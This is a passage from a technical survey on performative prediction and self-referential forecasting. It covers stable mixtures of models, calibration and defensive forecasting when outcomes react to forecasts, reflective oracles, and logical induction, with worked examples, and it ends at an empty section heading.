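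When the model has many parameters, the operator deploys one version and measures the average gradient of its loss on the resulting data. Because the loss is convex, any model that would have done better on those data lies on the downhill side of a flat boundary through the deployed model. The operator discards the uphill side, deploys another model from deep inside the remaining region, and repeats this until the region is so small that no alternative can beat every deployed model, on the data that model produced, by more than a tolerance τ. By the minimax theorem, some weighting of the deployed models then has a gap of at most about τ. The operator can compute the weights from the recorded gradients without deploying more models.

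The number of deployments is about

d log(1/τ),

up to a factor that is logarithmic in d and in the scale of the problem. The total amount of data grows as d/τ² for convex losses and d/τ for strongly convex ones. With 10 parameters and a tolerance of 0.001, d log(1/τ) is about 70, while the 1/τ² deployments of ordinary gradient descent come to a million, ignoring constants in both cases.

The advantage disappears for large models. With a million parameters and a tolerance of 0.01, d log(1/τ) is 4.6 million, while 1/τ² is 10,000. The new method is therefore most useful when the model has a modest number of parameters and high accuracy is needed.

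Farina and Perdomo also prove that no method can do much better in that case. They construct populations whose response to a model reveals only the value and slope of some convex function at that point. The average of any stable mixture is then close to the function's minimum, so finding such a mixture also solves the minimization problem. Known limits on how fast any method can minimize a convex function from such measurements therefore also apply to finding a stable mixture through deployments.

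### When one model can replace the mixture

An operator may not want to give similar people different predictions by chance. In the warning example, stability requires this randomness. If a forecaster always published the mixture's mean forecast of 0.406, no disaster would ever occur, and 0 would have been the better forecast. But when predictions influence outcomes weakly and smoothly, the operator can publish the mean instead of randomizing.

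This requires a slightly stricter kind of stability. For each deployed model θ, one can use the slope of the loss at θ to estimate the advantage of an alternative θ′, as the average of ∇ℓ(z; θ)·(θ − θ′). Because a convex loss lies above its tangents, this estimate is never smaller than the true advantage. A mixture is EVI-stable (for "expected variational inequality") if no alternative has a positive estimated advantage on average over the mixture. The halving method produces mixtures that are nearly EVI-stable.

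Let τ be the largest advantage by the slope estimate, θ̄ the mean of the mixture, and θ* the best model for the data that θ̄ produces. Farina and Perdomo prove that the stability gap of the single model θ̄ is at most

τ + ½(εβ − γ)(E‖θ − θ*‖² + E‖θ − θ̄‖²).

Replacing the mixture with its mean changes the data, which can alter the gradients by an amount proportional to εβ. The curvature γ of the loss counteracts this effect. If the influence ratio ρ = εβ/γ is at most 1, the second term is zero or negative, and the mean is stable to within τ. If ρ is greater than 1, the term can be positive and grows with the spread of the mixture.

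Ordinary stability of a mixture does not guarantee that its mean is stable, as one of their counterexamples shows. The outcome is two-thirds of the forecast, so ρ is 2/3 and the only stable single forecast is 0. The forecaster publishes 0 a quarter of the time and 1 the rest of the time. The outcomes are then 0 and 2/3, and the average squared error is 1/12. The best single forecast for these outcomes is their mean, 0.5, and its average squared error is also 1/12, so the mixture is exactly stable. But the mixture's mean, 0.75, is not stable, because publishing it produces an outcome of 0.5.

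The example also shows that a stable mixture can be inaccurate. This mixture's average forecast is 0.75, but its average outcome is 0.5. It is still stable because its own draws cause the pooled outcomes to vary, so its forecasts can follow that variation in a way that no single alternative model can.

Suppose depositors believe whatever a rating agency announces, and the agency tosses a coin each morning to decide whether to declare a bank doomed or sound. Every announcement comes true, so the agency's squared error is zero. Any single forecast would have had an average squared error of at least 0.25 on the same data. The mixture therefore more than meets the definition of stability, with a gap of −0.25, even though the agency knows nothing about banks and its announcements cause half of them to fail.

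### Noise as smoothing

Randomness can also remove a jump from the response itself. Suppose the officials misread the forecast p by an amount equally likely to be anywhere from −0.1 to +0.1. They fail to act when the number they read is 0.4 or less, so the probability of disaster falls evenly from 1 at a forecast of 0.3 to 0 at a forecast of 0.5. This is the same curve as for the 1,000 towns with different thresholds, and its fixed point is about 0.417. A forecaster can publish that number every time and be right about how often the disaster happens.

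The noise ensures that a self-consistent forecast exists, but it can still be hard to reach. As with the towns, full retraining overshoots because the slope is −5. If the forecaster instead moves a share s of the way from the current forecast to the latest disaster rate, each step multiplies the gap from the fixed point by 1 − 6s, so the forecasts converge if s is below one third. At exactly one third, they alternate forever between two values equally far from the fixed point.

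More noise would flatten the curve. If the error ranges from −h to +h, the slope is −1/(2h), so full retraining converges only if h is greater than 0.5. With that much noise, officials could read a forecast of 50% as anything from 0 to 100%. If h is only 0.01, the slope steepens to −50, and the forecaster must move less than 4% of the way toward the retrained forecast each time to converge.

The forecaster could also add the noise before publishing, which would have the same effect on careful readers. The published numbers would then form a mixture. With noise of up to 0.1 either way around 0.417, this mixture has a stability gap of about 0.052, ten times that of the earlier mixture of 0.4 and 0.41 with the right weights. Reducing the noise to 0.01 lowers the gap to about 0.005 but makes the response much steeper. In a related result from calibration theory, Vovk (2007), in *Continuous and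 randomized defensive forecasting*, derived randomized forecasting from continuous forecasting by blurring a critic's tests until they become continuous.

Real populations may already supply the noise. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, examined the usual assumption that people who want to pass a cutoff know the rule perfectly and respond to it perfectly. Under this assumption, applicants just below the cutoff raise their scores to meet it exactly and nobody else changes anything, so the distribution of scores should have a spike at the cutoff and a gap just below it.

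The evidence they collected mostly contradicts this. The distribution of FICO credit scores from 2003 is smooth around 620, a common cutoff for prime-rate loans. In a field experiment in Kenya, participants earned a reward if an app classified them as high earners. Even those who had seen the app's formula varied widely in how they responded to it. Scores on New York's high-school exit exams did jump at the passing marks, because teachers who knew the cutoffs raised marks just enough to clear them. The jumps disappeared after the state reformed its grading procedures.

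The assumption of perfect response also makes stability fragile. Jagadeesan and colleagues considered an institution that accepts everyone above a threshold and tries to make as few wrong decisions as possible. A stable threshold exists if all applicants respond perfectly or if none respond, but not if even a small share never respond and the rest respond perfectly. Whenever the threshold is higher than it would be without gaming, the institution can correct some mistakes about people who never respond by lowering it a little. This doesn't admit any more of the people who game the threshold, since none of them have scores just below it. But once the threshold is back at the level it would have without gaming, gaming makes it too low. Retraining therefore oscillates between two thresholds.

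Their alternative model gives each person a slightly wrong idea of the rule. A person responds perfectly to θ plus a random error with standard deviation σ. The share of the population that behaves differently under two rules θ and θ′ is then at most

‖θ − θ′‖/(2σ).

With the noise level σ at 0.5, moving a threshold by 0.1 changes the distribution by at most ten percentage points. For a single score with a threshold, a locally stable rule then provably exists, meaning one that small changes cannot improve to first order. It exists even when some people never respond. In a simulation with 100,000 people, this noise greatly reduced the oscillation.

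They also note that the bound implies that retraining converges for smooth and strongly convex losses, but this follows only when σ is large enough to bring the influence ratio below 1. As in the warning example, a little noise may be enough for a stable point to exist but far too little for retraining to converge to it.

### Where randomizing fails

A perfectly stable mixture may not exist. In the warning example, forecasts of 0.4 or less have a squared error of at least 0.36, because the disaster follows. Higher forecasts have an error of more than 0.16. If the forecaster publishes forecasts of 0.4 or less with probability q, the gap is therefore above (q − 0.4)² for every q below 1, and at least 0.36 when q is 1. The gap can approach zero but never reach it. Farina and Perdomo prove the same for a simpler case, in which the outcome is the sign of the model's single parameter. This matters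 little in practice, since a forecaster who rounds to whole percentages can achieve a gap of 0.005 in the warning example.

Losses that are not convex cause a more serious failure. Farina and Perdomo prove this with the loss 1 − (θ − z)², where θ lies between 0 and 1 and the outcome z always equals θ. The earlier story of Holmes and Moriarty fits this loss. Moriarty always goes to the same point as Holmes, so Holmes's loss is 1 wherever he goes and however he randomizes. Had he stayed at 0 while Moriarty went to the same places as before, his average loss would have been lower by E[θ²]. Had he stayed at 1, it would have been lower by E[(1 − θ)²]. Since

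½(θ² + (1 − θ)²) ≥ ¼

for every θ, at least one of these two alternatives improves on the mixture by 1/4 or more. Always going to the midpoint has a gap of exactly 1/4. Tossing a coin between 0 and 1 is worse, with a gap of 1/2.

The response in this example is continuous, with a sensitivity of 1. The failure comes entirely from the loss, so removing jumps from the response cannot fix it. Randomizing over models therefore replaces the condition on how people respond, but not the condition on the loss.

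The minimax argument shows where convexity is needed. Suppose the critic names two alternatives, 0 and 1, and gives them equal weight. If the loss is convex, the operator can reply by deploying their average, whose loss on any data is no higher than the mean of the two alternatives' losses. Holmes can't reply this way, because the point halfway between two good hiding places is worse for him than either.

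The coin toss would work if Moriarty had to choose before seeing the result. Many no-regret algorithms for non-convex problems similarly randomize in each round and assume that the opponent cannot see the current draw. People who receive a prediction do see the draw, so these algorithms do not give stable mixtures here.

A neural network's loss is not convex in its weights, so neither of Farina and Perdomo's existence proofs covers training a whole network. An operator can still use their results by freezing most of the network. If only the last layer is trained, with squared error or logistic loss, the loss is convex in the trained parameters. It is also convex in the blending weights when several fixed networks are combined. A no-regret algorithm on those parameters produces a stable mixture however people respond, but the mixture is stable only relative to other last layers or other blends.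 A network with different internal features might still do much better on the same data.

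## Calibrated forecasts when outcomes react to the forecast

A stable mixture has a low loss compared with the alternatives, but its forecasts may not match what happens. In the warning example, the disaster always follows a forecast of 0.4 and never follows 0.41. Calibration measures this match directly, by comparing stated probabilities with observed frequencies. In the 1980s statisticians asked whether a weather forecaster can guarantee calibration whatever the weather does. Their answers use randomization and smoothness, the same two remedies that later appeared in performative prediction.

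In *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics*, Foster and Hart (2018) treat forecasting as a game with many rounds. In round t, the forecaster chooses a forecast pₜ and an opponent chooses the outcome yₜ, which is 1 for rain and 0 for no rain. They measure the forecaster's failure by a calibration score, which is the average distance between each forecast value and the share of days with that forecast on which it rained. The average is weighted by how often the forecaster used each value. The opponent stands for any process that might produce the outcomes, malicious or not, so a guarantee against every opponent also covers every population that reacts to forecasts.

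### Why a predictable forecaster loses

Philip Dawid proved in 1982 that forecasters who follow the rules of probability always expect to be well calibrated. *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) showed that no such forecaster is calibrated in every possible world. In Oakes's example, the chance of rain depends on the forecast but never equals it. A forecast of 20%, for instance, makes rain 70% likely. The frequency of rain after any given forecast therefore approaches a number other than that forecast. The chance of rain must jump at some forecast, because if it varied continuously, some forecast would equal the chance of rain it produces.

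Dawid gave a more extreme example in the same year, in which it rains if the forecast is below 0.5 and stays dry otherwise. This is the warning example with a slightly different threshold. Every forecast is off by at least 0.5, and the calibration score is also at least 0.5.

Keeping the forecast secret does not help a forecaster who uses no randomness. Foster and Hart point out that an opponent who knows the method can compute each forecast from the same past data.

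### Hiding the draw

Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster who randomizes can bring forecasts and observed frequencies as close together as desired for any sequence of outcomes, without knowing how the outcomes are generated.

A version with only two forecasts, 25% and 75%, shows how this is possible. The forecaster aims for rain on at most about half of the days with a 25% forecast and on at least about half of the days with a 75% forecast. Let E be the number of rainy days minus dry days so far after forecasts of 25%, and let D be the number of dry days minus rainy days so far after forecasts of 75%. If E is zero or negative, the forecaster announces 25%. Otherwise, if D is zero or negative, the forecaster announces 75%. If both are positive, the forecaster chooses at random, announcing 25% with probability D/(D + E) and 75% with probability E/(D +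 E).

Suppose both are positive and it rains. A forecast of 25% raises E by one, and a forecast of 75% lowers D by one. On average, E² + D² therefore changes by

2E·D/(D + E) − 2D·E/(D + E) + 1 = 1.

On a dry day the signs of the first two terms swap, and the result is again 1. If we count negative values of E and D as zero, the opponent can raise the sum of squares by at most one per day on average, so after T days E and D are typically no larger than √T. After 10,000 days, that is an imbalance of about 100 days, or 1%. A finer grid of forecasts gives a closer match. Gupta and Ramdas (2022) proved in *Faster online calibration without randomization* that no method can improve on the 1/√T rate in general.

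The two terms cancel only because the weather is the same whichever number the forecaster draws. The opponent may know the method, the full record and even the odds of today's draw, but has to act before seeing the result. An opponent who saw the draw first could make it rain after every 25% forecast and keep it dry after every 75% forecast, so E and D would only grow.

Unlike the weather, depositors and officials can react to a forecast. Kakade and Foster (2008), in *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium*, note that randomized forecasts are difficult to announce publicly because the draw must stay hidden. A pollster who seals a prediction until voting ends is playing Foster and Vohra's game. A pollster who publishes it a week earlier plays what Foster and Hart call the leaky version, in which the opponent sees the forecast first. Dawid's opponent wins the leaky version even against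 a forecaster who randomizes, because it reacts to the number drawn.

### Tests that ignore tiny differences

Forecasters who make their forecasts public can still pass a calibration test if their critics relax it slightly by treating nearly identical forecasts as the same. In the hospital example, forecasts of 0.499 and 0.500 almost passed this relaxed test, although neither was accurate.

Kakade and Foster made this idea precise as weak calibration. The forecaster passes a test w, which gives each forecast a weight between 0 and 1, if

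(1/T) Σ w(pₜ)(yₜ − pₜ)

goes to zero as the number of rounds T grows. Weak calibration allows only smooth tests, meaning those whose slope has a limit, such as a tent-shaped weight that is 1 at 30% and falls steadily to 0 on either side. Foster and Hart's smooth calibration averages each forecast with its neighbors and is essentially equivalent.

A forecaster can guarantee this kind of calibration without randomness, even in the leaky game. Against Dawid's opponent, the forecaster can simply alternate between 49.99% and 50.01%. It then rains every other day, and every forecast is close to 50%. Foster and Hart prove that a suitable method works against every opponent, even if the forecaster remembers only a fixed number of past rounds.

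| What the outcome may depend on | Ordinary calibration | Smooth calibration |
|---|---|---|
| The past and the forecaster's method, but not the current draw | Possible, but only by randomizing | Possible without randomizing |
| The published forecast as well | Impossible to guarantee | Possible without randomizing |

When the response function f is continuous and stays the same, a smoothly calibrated forecaster eventually finds its fixed points. Outcomes after forecasts near p have a frequency near f(p), and calibration requires that frequency to be near p, so f(p) must be close to p for most forecasts. Finding a fixed point is easy for a yes-or-no event, but with many possible outcomes it becomes as hard as finding a single stable model under strong influence. Hazan and Kakade proved in *(weak) Calibration is Computationally Hard* (2012) that a fast method for weak calibration in that case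 would yield a fast method for every problem in PPAD.

Kakade and Foster applied their result to games in which a forecaster publicly announces what all the players are likely to do. Each player privately rounds the forecast at random to a nearby point on a grid and plays the best reply to the rounded version. Best replies can switch abruptly, but the random rounding makes the players' average behavior change continuously with the forecast. Most of the forecasts are then close to an approximate Nash equilibrium. Reaching this stage can take time that grows exponentially with the number of players and actions.

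### Defensive forecasting

Vovk, Takemura and Shafer (2005), in *Defensive Forecasting*, found a much simpler way to produce such forecasts. Their critic, called Skeptic, bets against the forecaster. Before each round, Skeptic announces a stake S(p) for every forecast p that the forecaster might publish. If the outcome is y, Skeptic wins

S(p)(y − p).

A positive stake is a bet that p is too low, and a negative one is a bet that it is too high. If Skeptic grows rich, the forecasts were bad. But if S is continuous, the forecaster can always prevent Skeptic from winning anything:

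- If S(p) = 0 for some p, the forecaster publishes that p.
- If S is positive everywhere, the forecaster publishes 1. No outcome can be higher than 1, so Skeptic cannot win.
- If S is negative everywhere, the forecaster publishes 0.

There is no other case, because a continuous stake cannot change sign without being zero somewhere, by the intermediate value theorem. The proof that a continuous response has a self-consistent forecast applied this theorem to f(p) − p, which the forecaster usually does not know. Here the theorem applies to the stake, which Skeptic announces in advance, so the outcome can depend on the forecast in any way, and the forecaster does not need to know how.

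The K29 algorithm, which Vovk and colleagues derived from this argument, computes the stake from the forecaster's own record:

Sₜ(p) = Σ K(p, pᵢ)(yᵢ − pᵢ), summed over all past rounds i.

The function K, called a kernel, measures how similar two forecasts are. One choice is exp(−(p − pᵢ)²/(4σ²)), which is 1 for identical forecasts and close to 0 for forecasts much more than σ apart. Sₜ(p) is then roughly the total past error of forecasts similar to p. It is positive if events followed those forecasts more often than the forecasts implied. In each round the algorithm takes these steps:

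1. If Sₜ(1) is zero or positive, publish 1.
2. Otherwise, if Sₜ(0) is zero or negative, publish 0.
3. Otherwise, Sₜ is positive at 0 and negative at 1, so by the intermediate value theorem it is zero somewhere between. Find that point by repeated halving and publish it.

With the simple kernel K(p, p′) = 1 + pp′, we can follow the algorithm by hand. The stake is then A + Bp, where A is the sum of all past errors y − p, and B is the same sum with each error multiplied by its forecast. In the warning example, the algorithm first publishes 1. The officials act and no disaster happens, so A and B are both −1. The stake is now negative everywhere, so the algorithm publishes 0, and the disaster happens. After five rounds A is 1 and B is −2. The stake 1 − 2p is zero at 0.5, which becomes the next forecast. The first twelve forecasts are

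1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0.5, 0.222, 0.615, 0.270, 0.617, 0.294, 0.610.

They slowly close in on the officials' threshold of 0.4 from both sides, although the algorithm does nothing but correct its past errors.

A kernel of this kind corresponds to a list of tests c₁, c₂ and so on, with K(p, p′) = Σ cⱼ(p)cⱼ(p′). In the example the tests are 1 and p. Let Vⱼ be the sum of cⱼ(p)(y − p) over all rounds so far. Each new round changes the sum of the squares Vⱼ² by

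2Sₜ(p)(y − p) + K(p, p)(y − p)².

The algorithm chooses p so that 2Sₜ(p)(y − p) is zero or negative for either outcome y. If K(p, p) is at most M, the sum of squares is therefore at most MT after T rounds, and the average error on each test is at most √(M/T). For the two tests in the example, M is 2, so 20,000 rounds bring both errors to 0.01 or less. The opponent gains nothing by seeing the forecast first, because neither outcome can make the term positive. In the game with hidden draws, the corresponding term was zero only on average over the draw.

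*In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) describes a kernel that covers every test with a slope of at most one, which gives smooth calibration. It also shows that a weak set of tests is easy to pass. If the only test is whether the average forecast matches the overall frequency, the forecaster can pass by always repeating the last outcome. In the warning example, this rule alternates between 0 and 1, just as plain retraining does. Over the long run, the average forecast matches the share of disasters even though every forecast is completely wrong.

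The method can also track real changes. Vovk and colleagues ran K29 on 1,000 simulated tosses of a fair coin, followed by 1,000 zeros. During the coin tosses, its forecasts nearly matched those of a standard rule based on past frequency, and they fell fairly quickly once the zeros began. For outcomes with more than two possibilities, *Defensive forecasting for linear protocols*, a 2005 paper by an overlapping group, replaces the intermediate value theorem with the Schauder-Tikhonov fixed-point theorem, which generalizes Brouwer's.

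### A guarantee for any response

Perdomo's 2025 paper applies these algorithms to populations that react to predictions. Each person has features x, which the forecasts do not affect. The forecaster draws a forecast p for that person, and the outcome y can depend on x and p in any way, including with jumps. A predictor is *performatively multicalibrated* to within ε if

|E[c(x, p)(y − p)]| ≤ ε

for every test c in a chosen collection C. A test can single out a group, such as patients over 65, so that errors in one group can't cancel opposite errors in another. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, describe calibration in general as a limit on what tests can tell apart. A predictor is calibrated, in this view, if the tests cannot distinguish the real outcomes from outcomes drawn with the stated probabilities.

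To build such a predictor, the forecaster runs K29 on n people in turn and saves the prediction rule from each round. For each new person, the forecaster draws one of the saved rules at random and publishes its forecast. Suppose that C is finite and that its tests take values between −1 and 1 and are continuous in p. Perdomo proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error on every test is at most

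√(|C|/n) + 4√((log|C| + log(1/δ))/n).

The term √(|C|/n) comes from K29. The rest of the bound accounts for chance variation in the sample and comes from a martingale argument like the one for stable mixtures. With 100 tests, a million people and a δ of 1%, the bound is about 0.022. No method can improve on the 1/√n rate in general, because even the bias of an ordinary coin can't be estimated at a faster rate.

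Passing a few of these tests is enough for stability under squared error. For any alternative predictor h, which gives the forecast h(x),

(h(x) − y)² − (p − y)² = (h(x) − p)² + 2(h(x) − p)(p − y).

The square (h(x) − p)² is never negative. The average of the remaining term is twice the difference between the errors for the tests c = h(x) and c = p. If both errors are at most ε, the alternative can beat the predictor by at most 4ε. Perdomo's version of the theorem has a bound of 2ε because it halves the squared error.

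Stability therefore requires much less than calibration. Neither test singles out a particular forecast value, and both are continuous in p. The alternatives can even be neural networks, although a network's loss is not convex in its weights. The predictor does not have to be one of these networks, so it can publish whatever number K29 chooses. However, the general bound covers only a finite list of networks and weakens as the list grows.

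### What continuous tests miss

Under the earlier mixture, which publishes 0.4 with probability 0.4 and 0.4 + a otherwise, the disaster follows only the lower forecast. The error on a test c is

0.24[c(0.4) − c(0.4 + a)] − 0.6a·c(0.4 + a).

If c lies between 0 and 1 and has a slope of at most one, this error is at most 0.84a in size, which is less than 0.001 when a is 0.001. But a test that gives weight 1 to a forecast of exactly 0.4 and weight 0 to all others has an error of 0.24, however small a is. The ordinary calibration score is about 0.48, almost as bad as Dawid's opponent can make it.

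Vovk and colleagues point out that an observer who can measure forecasts only to a limited precision will never notice such a failure. This is a fair defense when nobody cares about the difference between 0.4 and 0.401, but in the warning example the officials base their decision on exactly that difference. Anyone who knows their rule can tell from the published number whether the disaster will happen, even though the forecast probability is about 40%. Any jump in the response means that someone is already treating forecasts just below a threshold differently from those just above it.

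The introduction to Perdomo's paper omits this limit when it describes a predictor that passes tests based on "all bounded functions". The formal theorem, which is about a predictor that passes the tests but still has almost the worst possible performative risk, requires the tests to be continuous in the forecast. Without that condition the claim would be false, because the response in Perdomo's example has no fixed point, so a discontinuous test can detect an error at either of the two published values.

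One predictor can be guaranteed to pass all the tests at once only if the tests share a limit on their slope, as in smooth calibration. Continuity alone is not enough, because the proof chooses the two forecasts to suit a given test, placing them so close together that the test can barely separate them. Once the forecasts are fixed, a steeper continuous test can separate them again.

Random rounding can turn smooth calibration into approximate ordinary calibration if people react to the unrounded forecast. In Kakade and Foster's example, a reader who sees a forecast of 0.8606 records 0.87 with probability 6% and 0.86 otherwise. The chance of recording a given number changes continuously with the published forecast, so the rounding acts as a smooth test. If the forecaster in the warning example publishes 0.4 and 0.4001 in the right proportions, a reader who rounds this way to whole percentages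 records 0.40 more than 99% of the time, and the disaster follows about 40% of those forecasts. If the officials received the rounded number instead, they would almost never act, and the disaster would follow every forecast of 0.40.

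## Programs that predict systems containing themselves

Suppose someone asks a program whether a certain machine will output 1, and the machine reads the program's answer and outputs 0 if it is yes and 1 if it is no. No fixed answer is right, and the program can't get around this by simulating the machine, because the simulated machine would run the program, which would simulate the machine, and so on forever.

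Researchers in agent foundations, the study of idealized reasoners, have found two ways to make prediction well defined when the predictor is part of the system it predicts. Reflective oracles can randomize their answers. Logical induction gives deterministic answers but requires that reactions to them be continuous.

### An oracle that may toss a coin

In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions for a program. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, defined one that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. A query names a machine M and a rational number p, and asks:

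Is the probability that M outputs 1 greater than p?

M may toss coins and may query the same oracle, even about itself. An oracle is *reflective* if it meets these conditions for every machine that is certain to halt with an output of 0 or 1:

- If the probability is greater than p, the oracle always answers yes.
- If the probability is less than p, the oracle always answers no.
- If the probability equals p, the oracle may give either answer, or choose between them at random with any odds.

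The contrary machine queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above 0.5, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability x, the machine outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. If 1 − x were above 0.5, the oracle would always have to answer yes, but then the machine would never output 1. If 1 − x were below 0.5, the oracle would always have to answer no, but then the machine would always output 1. So x must be 0.5, and the oracle may answer either way because the machine's probability of outputting 1 is exactly 0.5. If the rules required a fixed answer in this case, no reflective oracle could exist.

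By the same calculation, the oracle in the warning example must report 60% of the time that the probability of disaster is above 0.4, which makes that probability exactly 0.4. The nearly stable mixture of forecasts had the same 60/40 weights.

A machine that follows the oracle's answer instead of reversing it has several solutions. If it outputs 1 whenever the oracle puts the probability of that output above 0.5, then x can be 0, 0.5 or 1. As with the bank's three self-consistent forecasts, the definition gives no reason to choose one over the others.

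Random answers help because they make each machine's average behavior continuous. A program can branch abruptly on a yes or a no, but its chance of outputting 1 changes gradually with the probability x of a yes. This chance is 1 − x for the contrary machine, and x² for a machine that makes the same query twice and outputs 1 only if both answers are yes.

A program can also locate another machine's probability by repeatedly halving the range it could lie in, but it can't confirm that the probability is exactly 0.5, because the oracle's answer at that point may be random. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) point out in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that this limit prevents the contradiction.

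### The existence proof

The contrary machine needs only one number, but a reflective oracle must be right about every machine at once, including machines that ask about each other. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano describe a candidate oracle by two lists. One gives the probability of a yes to each query (M, p), and the other gives a supposed probability, eval(M), that each machine outputs 1. They then define a rule for revising both lists:

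- For the query (M, p), the revised probability of a yes is 1 if eval(M) is above p and 0 if it is below p. If the two are equal, any number from 0 to 1 is allowed.
- For the machine M, the rule follows one step of its computation. If M tosses a coin or queries the oracle, the revised eval(M) is the average over the states that may follow, weighted by their probabilities. If M has halted, it is the actual output.

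If this rule can return a pair of lists unchanged, that pair gives a reflective oracle. Every entry lies between 0 and 1, so the possible pairs form a convex, compact set with infinitely many dimensions. A version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem covers such sets. It requires that the allowed revisions of each pair form a convex set. It also requires that if a sequence of pairs and a corresponding sequence of allowed revisions both converge, the limit of the revisions is an allowed revision of the limit of the pairs.

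Random answers must be allowed when eval(M) equals p. As eval(M) approaches p from above, the revised probability of a yes stays at 1, so 1 must also be allowed at p. The same argument from below shows that 0 must be allowed there too. Since the allowed values can have no gaps, every probability between 0 and 1 must be allowed as well.

The proof also covers machines that may run forever. If M outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise never halts, then eval(M) can be anything from 0.3 to 0.5, depending on how the oracle in effect divides the remaining probability of 0.2 between the two outputs.

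### Nash equilibrium without special players

Fallenstein and colleagues wanted to describe a game's players as ordinary programs inside the world rather than as a separate kind of object. Their example is Matching Pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins it if they differ. If each player could perfectly predict the other's fixed choice, one of them would always want to switch.

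In their construction, each player asks the oracle which choice has the higher expected payoff. To fit this into the oracle's format, the player defines a machine that outputs 1 with probability

(u(heads) − u(tails) + 1)/2,

where u is the expected payoff, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. This probability is above 0.5 exactly when heads is better. The player then chooses heads if the oracle answers yes to the query with p = 0.5.

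Let a and b be the probabilities that the first and second players choose heads. The first player's machine outputs 1 with probability b, and the second player's with probability 1 − a. If a were above 0.5, the second player would always choose tails, and so would the first, which contradicts a being above 0.5. If a were below 0.5, both would always choose heads, which is also a contradiction. So a is 0.5. Then b must be 0.5 too, because otherwise the first player would always choose the same side. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium. Neither player tosses a coin, so all the randomness comes from the oracle.

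In general, the oracle's answers to such players are reflective if and only if the players' strategies form a Nash equilibrium. If a game has several equilibria, each one has a reflective oracle that leads to it.

Conversely, for a finite set of queries about machines that make a limited number of calls, Fallenstein and colleagues construct a game whose equilibria give reflective answers. The contrary machine becomes a game with three players. The main player's probability of choosing 1 represents the oracle's probability of answering yes. A copy player supplies the answer that the machine reads, and the third player's payoffs force the copy to choose 1 with the same probability as the main player. The main player gets 0.5 for choosing 0. For choosing 1, it gets the machine's output, which is 1 if the copy chose 0 and 0 otherwise. In equilibrium, the main player chooses 1 half the time.

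Any method for finding equilibria can therefore find reflective answers for such a set, but the search can be slow. Reflective answers to the players' queries form a Nash equilibrium, so finding them is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium.

### Computability and self-prediction

No reflective oracle is computable. If one were, the contrary machine could compute the probability that the oracle answers yes, instead of querying it. The machine could output 0 if yes was more likely than not, and 1 otherwise. Its output would then be certain, so the oracle would have to predict it with certainty, which leads to the original contradiction.

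Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, proved that some reflective oracles are limit-computable. This means that a program can print estimates that converge to the oracle's probabilities, although nobody can tell at any given time how close the latest estimate is. Their program searches through partial oracles that cover more and more queries with increasing precision, and discards the inconsistent ones. They also proved that a reflective oracle is not enough to decide in general whether programs halt. Not all reflective oracles are limit-computable. Wyeth and colleagues note that any probability distribution over sequences is computable with the help of some reflective oracle, since an oracle can fill in the missing probabilities of machines that never halt.

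These oracles can let an ideal predictor consider worlds that contain it. Solomonoff induction, the standard model of such a predictor, averages the predictions of all computable hypotheses, giving shorter ones more weight. This average is not computable, so the predictor is not among its own hypotheses. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, explains that an ordinary deterministic oracle does not solve this problem, because averaging over the hypotheses that use the oracle gives a predictor that cannot be computed even with that oracle.

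With a reflective oracle, the predictor belongs to its own class of hypotheses and competes well with all of them. If a hypothesis takes 100 bits to describe, the predictor's total logarithmic loss exceeds that hypothesis's loss by at most 100 bits, however long the data run. Kusum also proves that the predictor learns partial patterns, such as every second bit repeating the one before, even if the remaining bits follow no computable rule. Ordinary Solomonoff induction can fail to learn this pattern.

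The forum post *resource limited reflective oracles* sketches a computable version that has to be right only about machines with limited running time. The post limits the total running time of a chain of calls, because if each machine were limited separately, every call could pass a longer time limit to the next, and the chain could then simulate any computation that halts. The post describes its results as very preliminary, and a commenter thought the existence proof was not yet rigorous.

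### Prices for mathematical sentences

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that an ordinary computer could in principle run. It assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences that nobody has yet proved or refuted, such as a claim about a distant digit of π. These sentences can also describe what a program will output, so they can be about the algorithm's own probabilities. *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents the algorithm as one answer to the problem of logical uncertainty.

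The algorithm treats a sentence's probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Each day a slow process of deduction adds proven theorems, the algorithm sets new prices, and traders buy and sell at those prices. The prices form a *logical inductor* if no trader with strategies computable in polynomial time can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

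Traders see the day's prices before they trade, and the algorithm has to predict the trades when it sets the prices. Suppose a sentence is true if and only if its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader can buy one share when the price is below 50 cents, since the sentence is then true, and sell one otherwise, since it is then false. This trader gains at least 50 cents every day.

Garrabrant and colleagues rule out this trader by requiring the number of shares traded to be a continuous function of the prices. A permitted trader might buy one share at 49 cents, half a share at 49.5 and none at 50, and sell above that. The researchers interpret the rule as a limit on how precisely traders can see prices, so that a small enough change in price barely changes what a trader does.

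With many sentences, the algorithm has to find all the prices together. The proof that suitable prices exist uses a simple adjustment, applied to every sentence at once:

new price = max(0, min(1, old price + shares the trader would buy)),

where sales count as negative purchases. The adjustment is continuous because the trades are, so by Brouwer's theorem some set of prices stays unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys only sentences that already cost $1 and sells only sentences that cost nothing, so no trade can make a profit. For a single sentence, this is how defensive forecasting chooses a forecast that Skeptic cannot profit from.

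The exact prices may not be rational numbers, so the algorithm searches through rational ones until it finds prices at which the trader can make at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n. The trader's total profit over all days is then at most one dollar. The algorithm handles every trader at once by combining them into a single firm, adding one more trader each day and capping each trader's losses. If any trader could make unlimited profits, the firm could too, which the algorithm prevents.

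### A sentence about its own price

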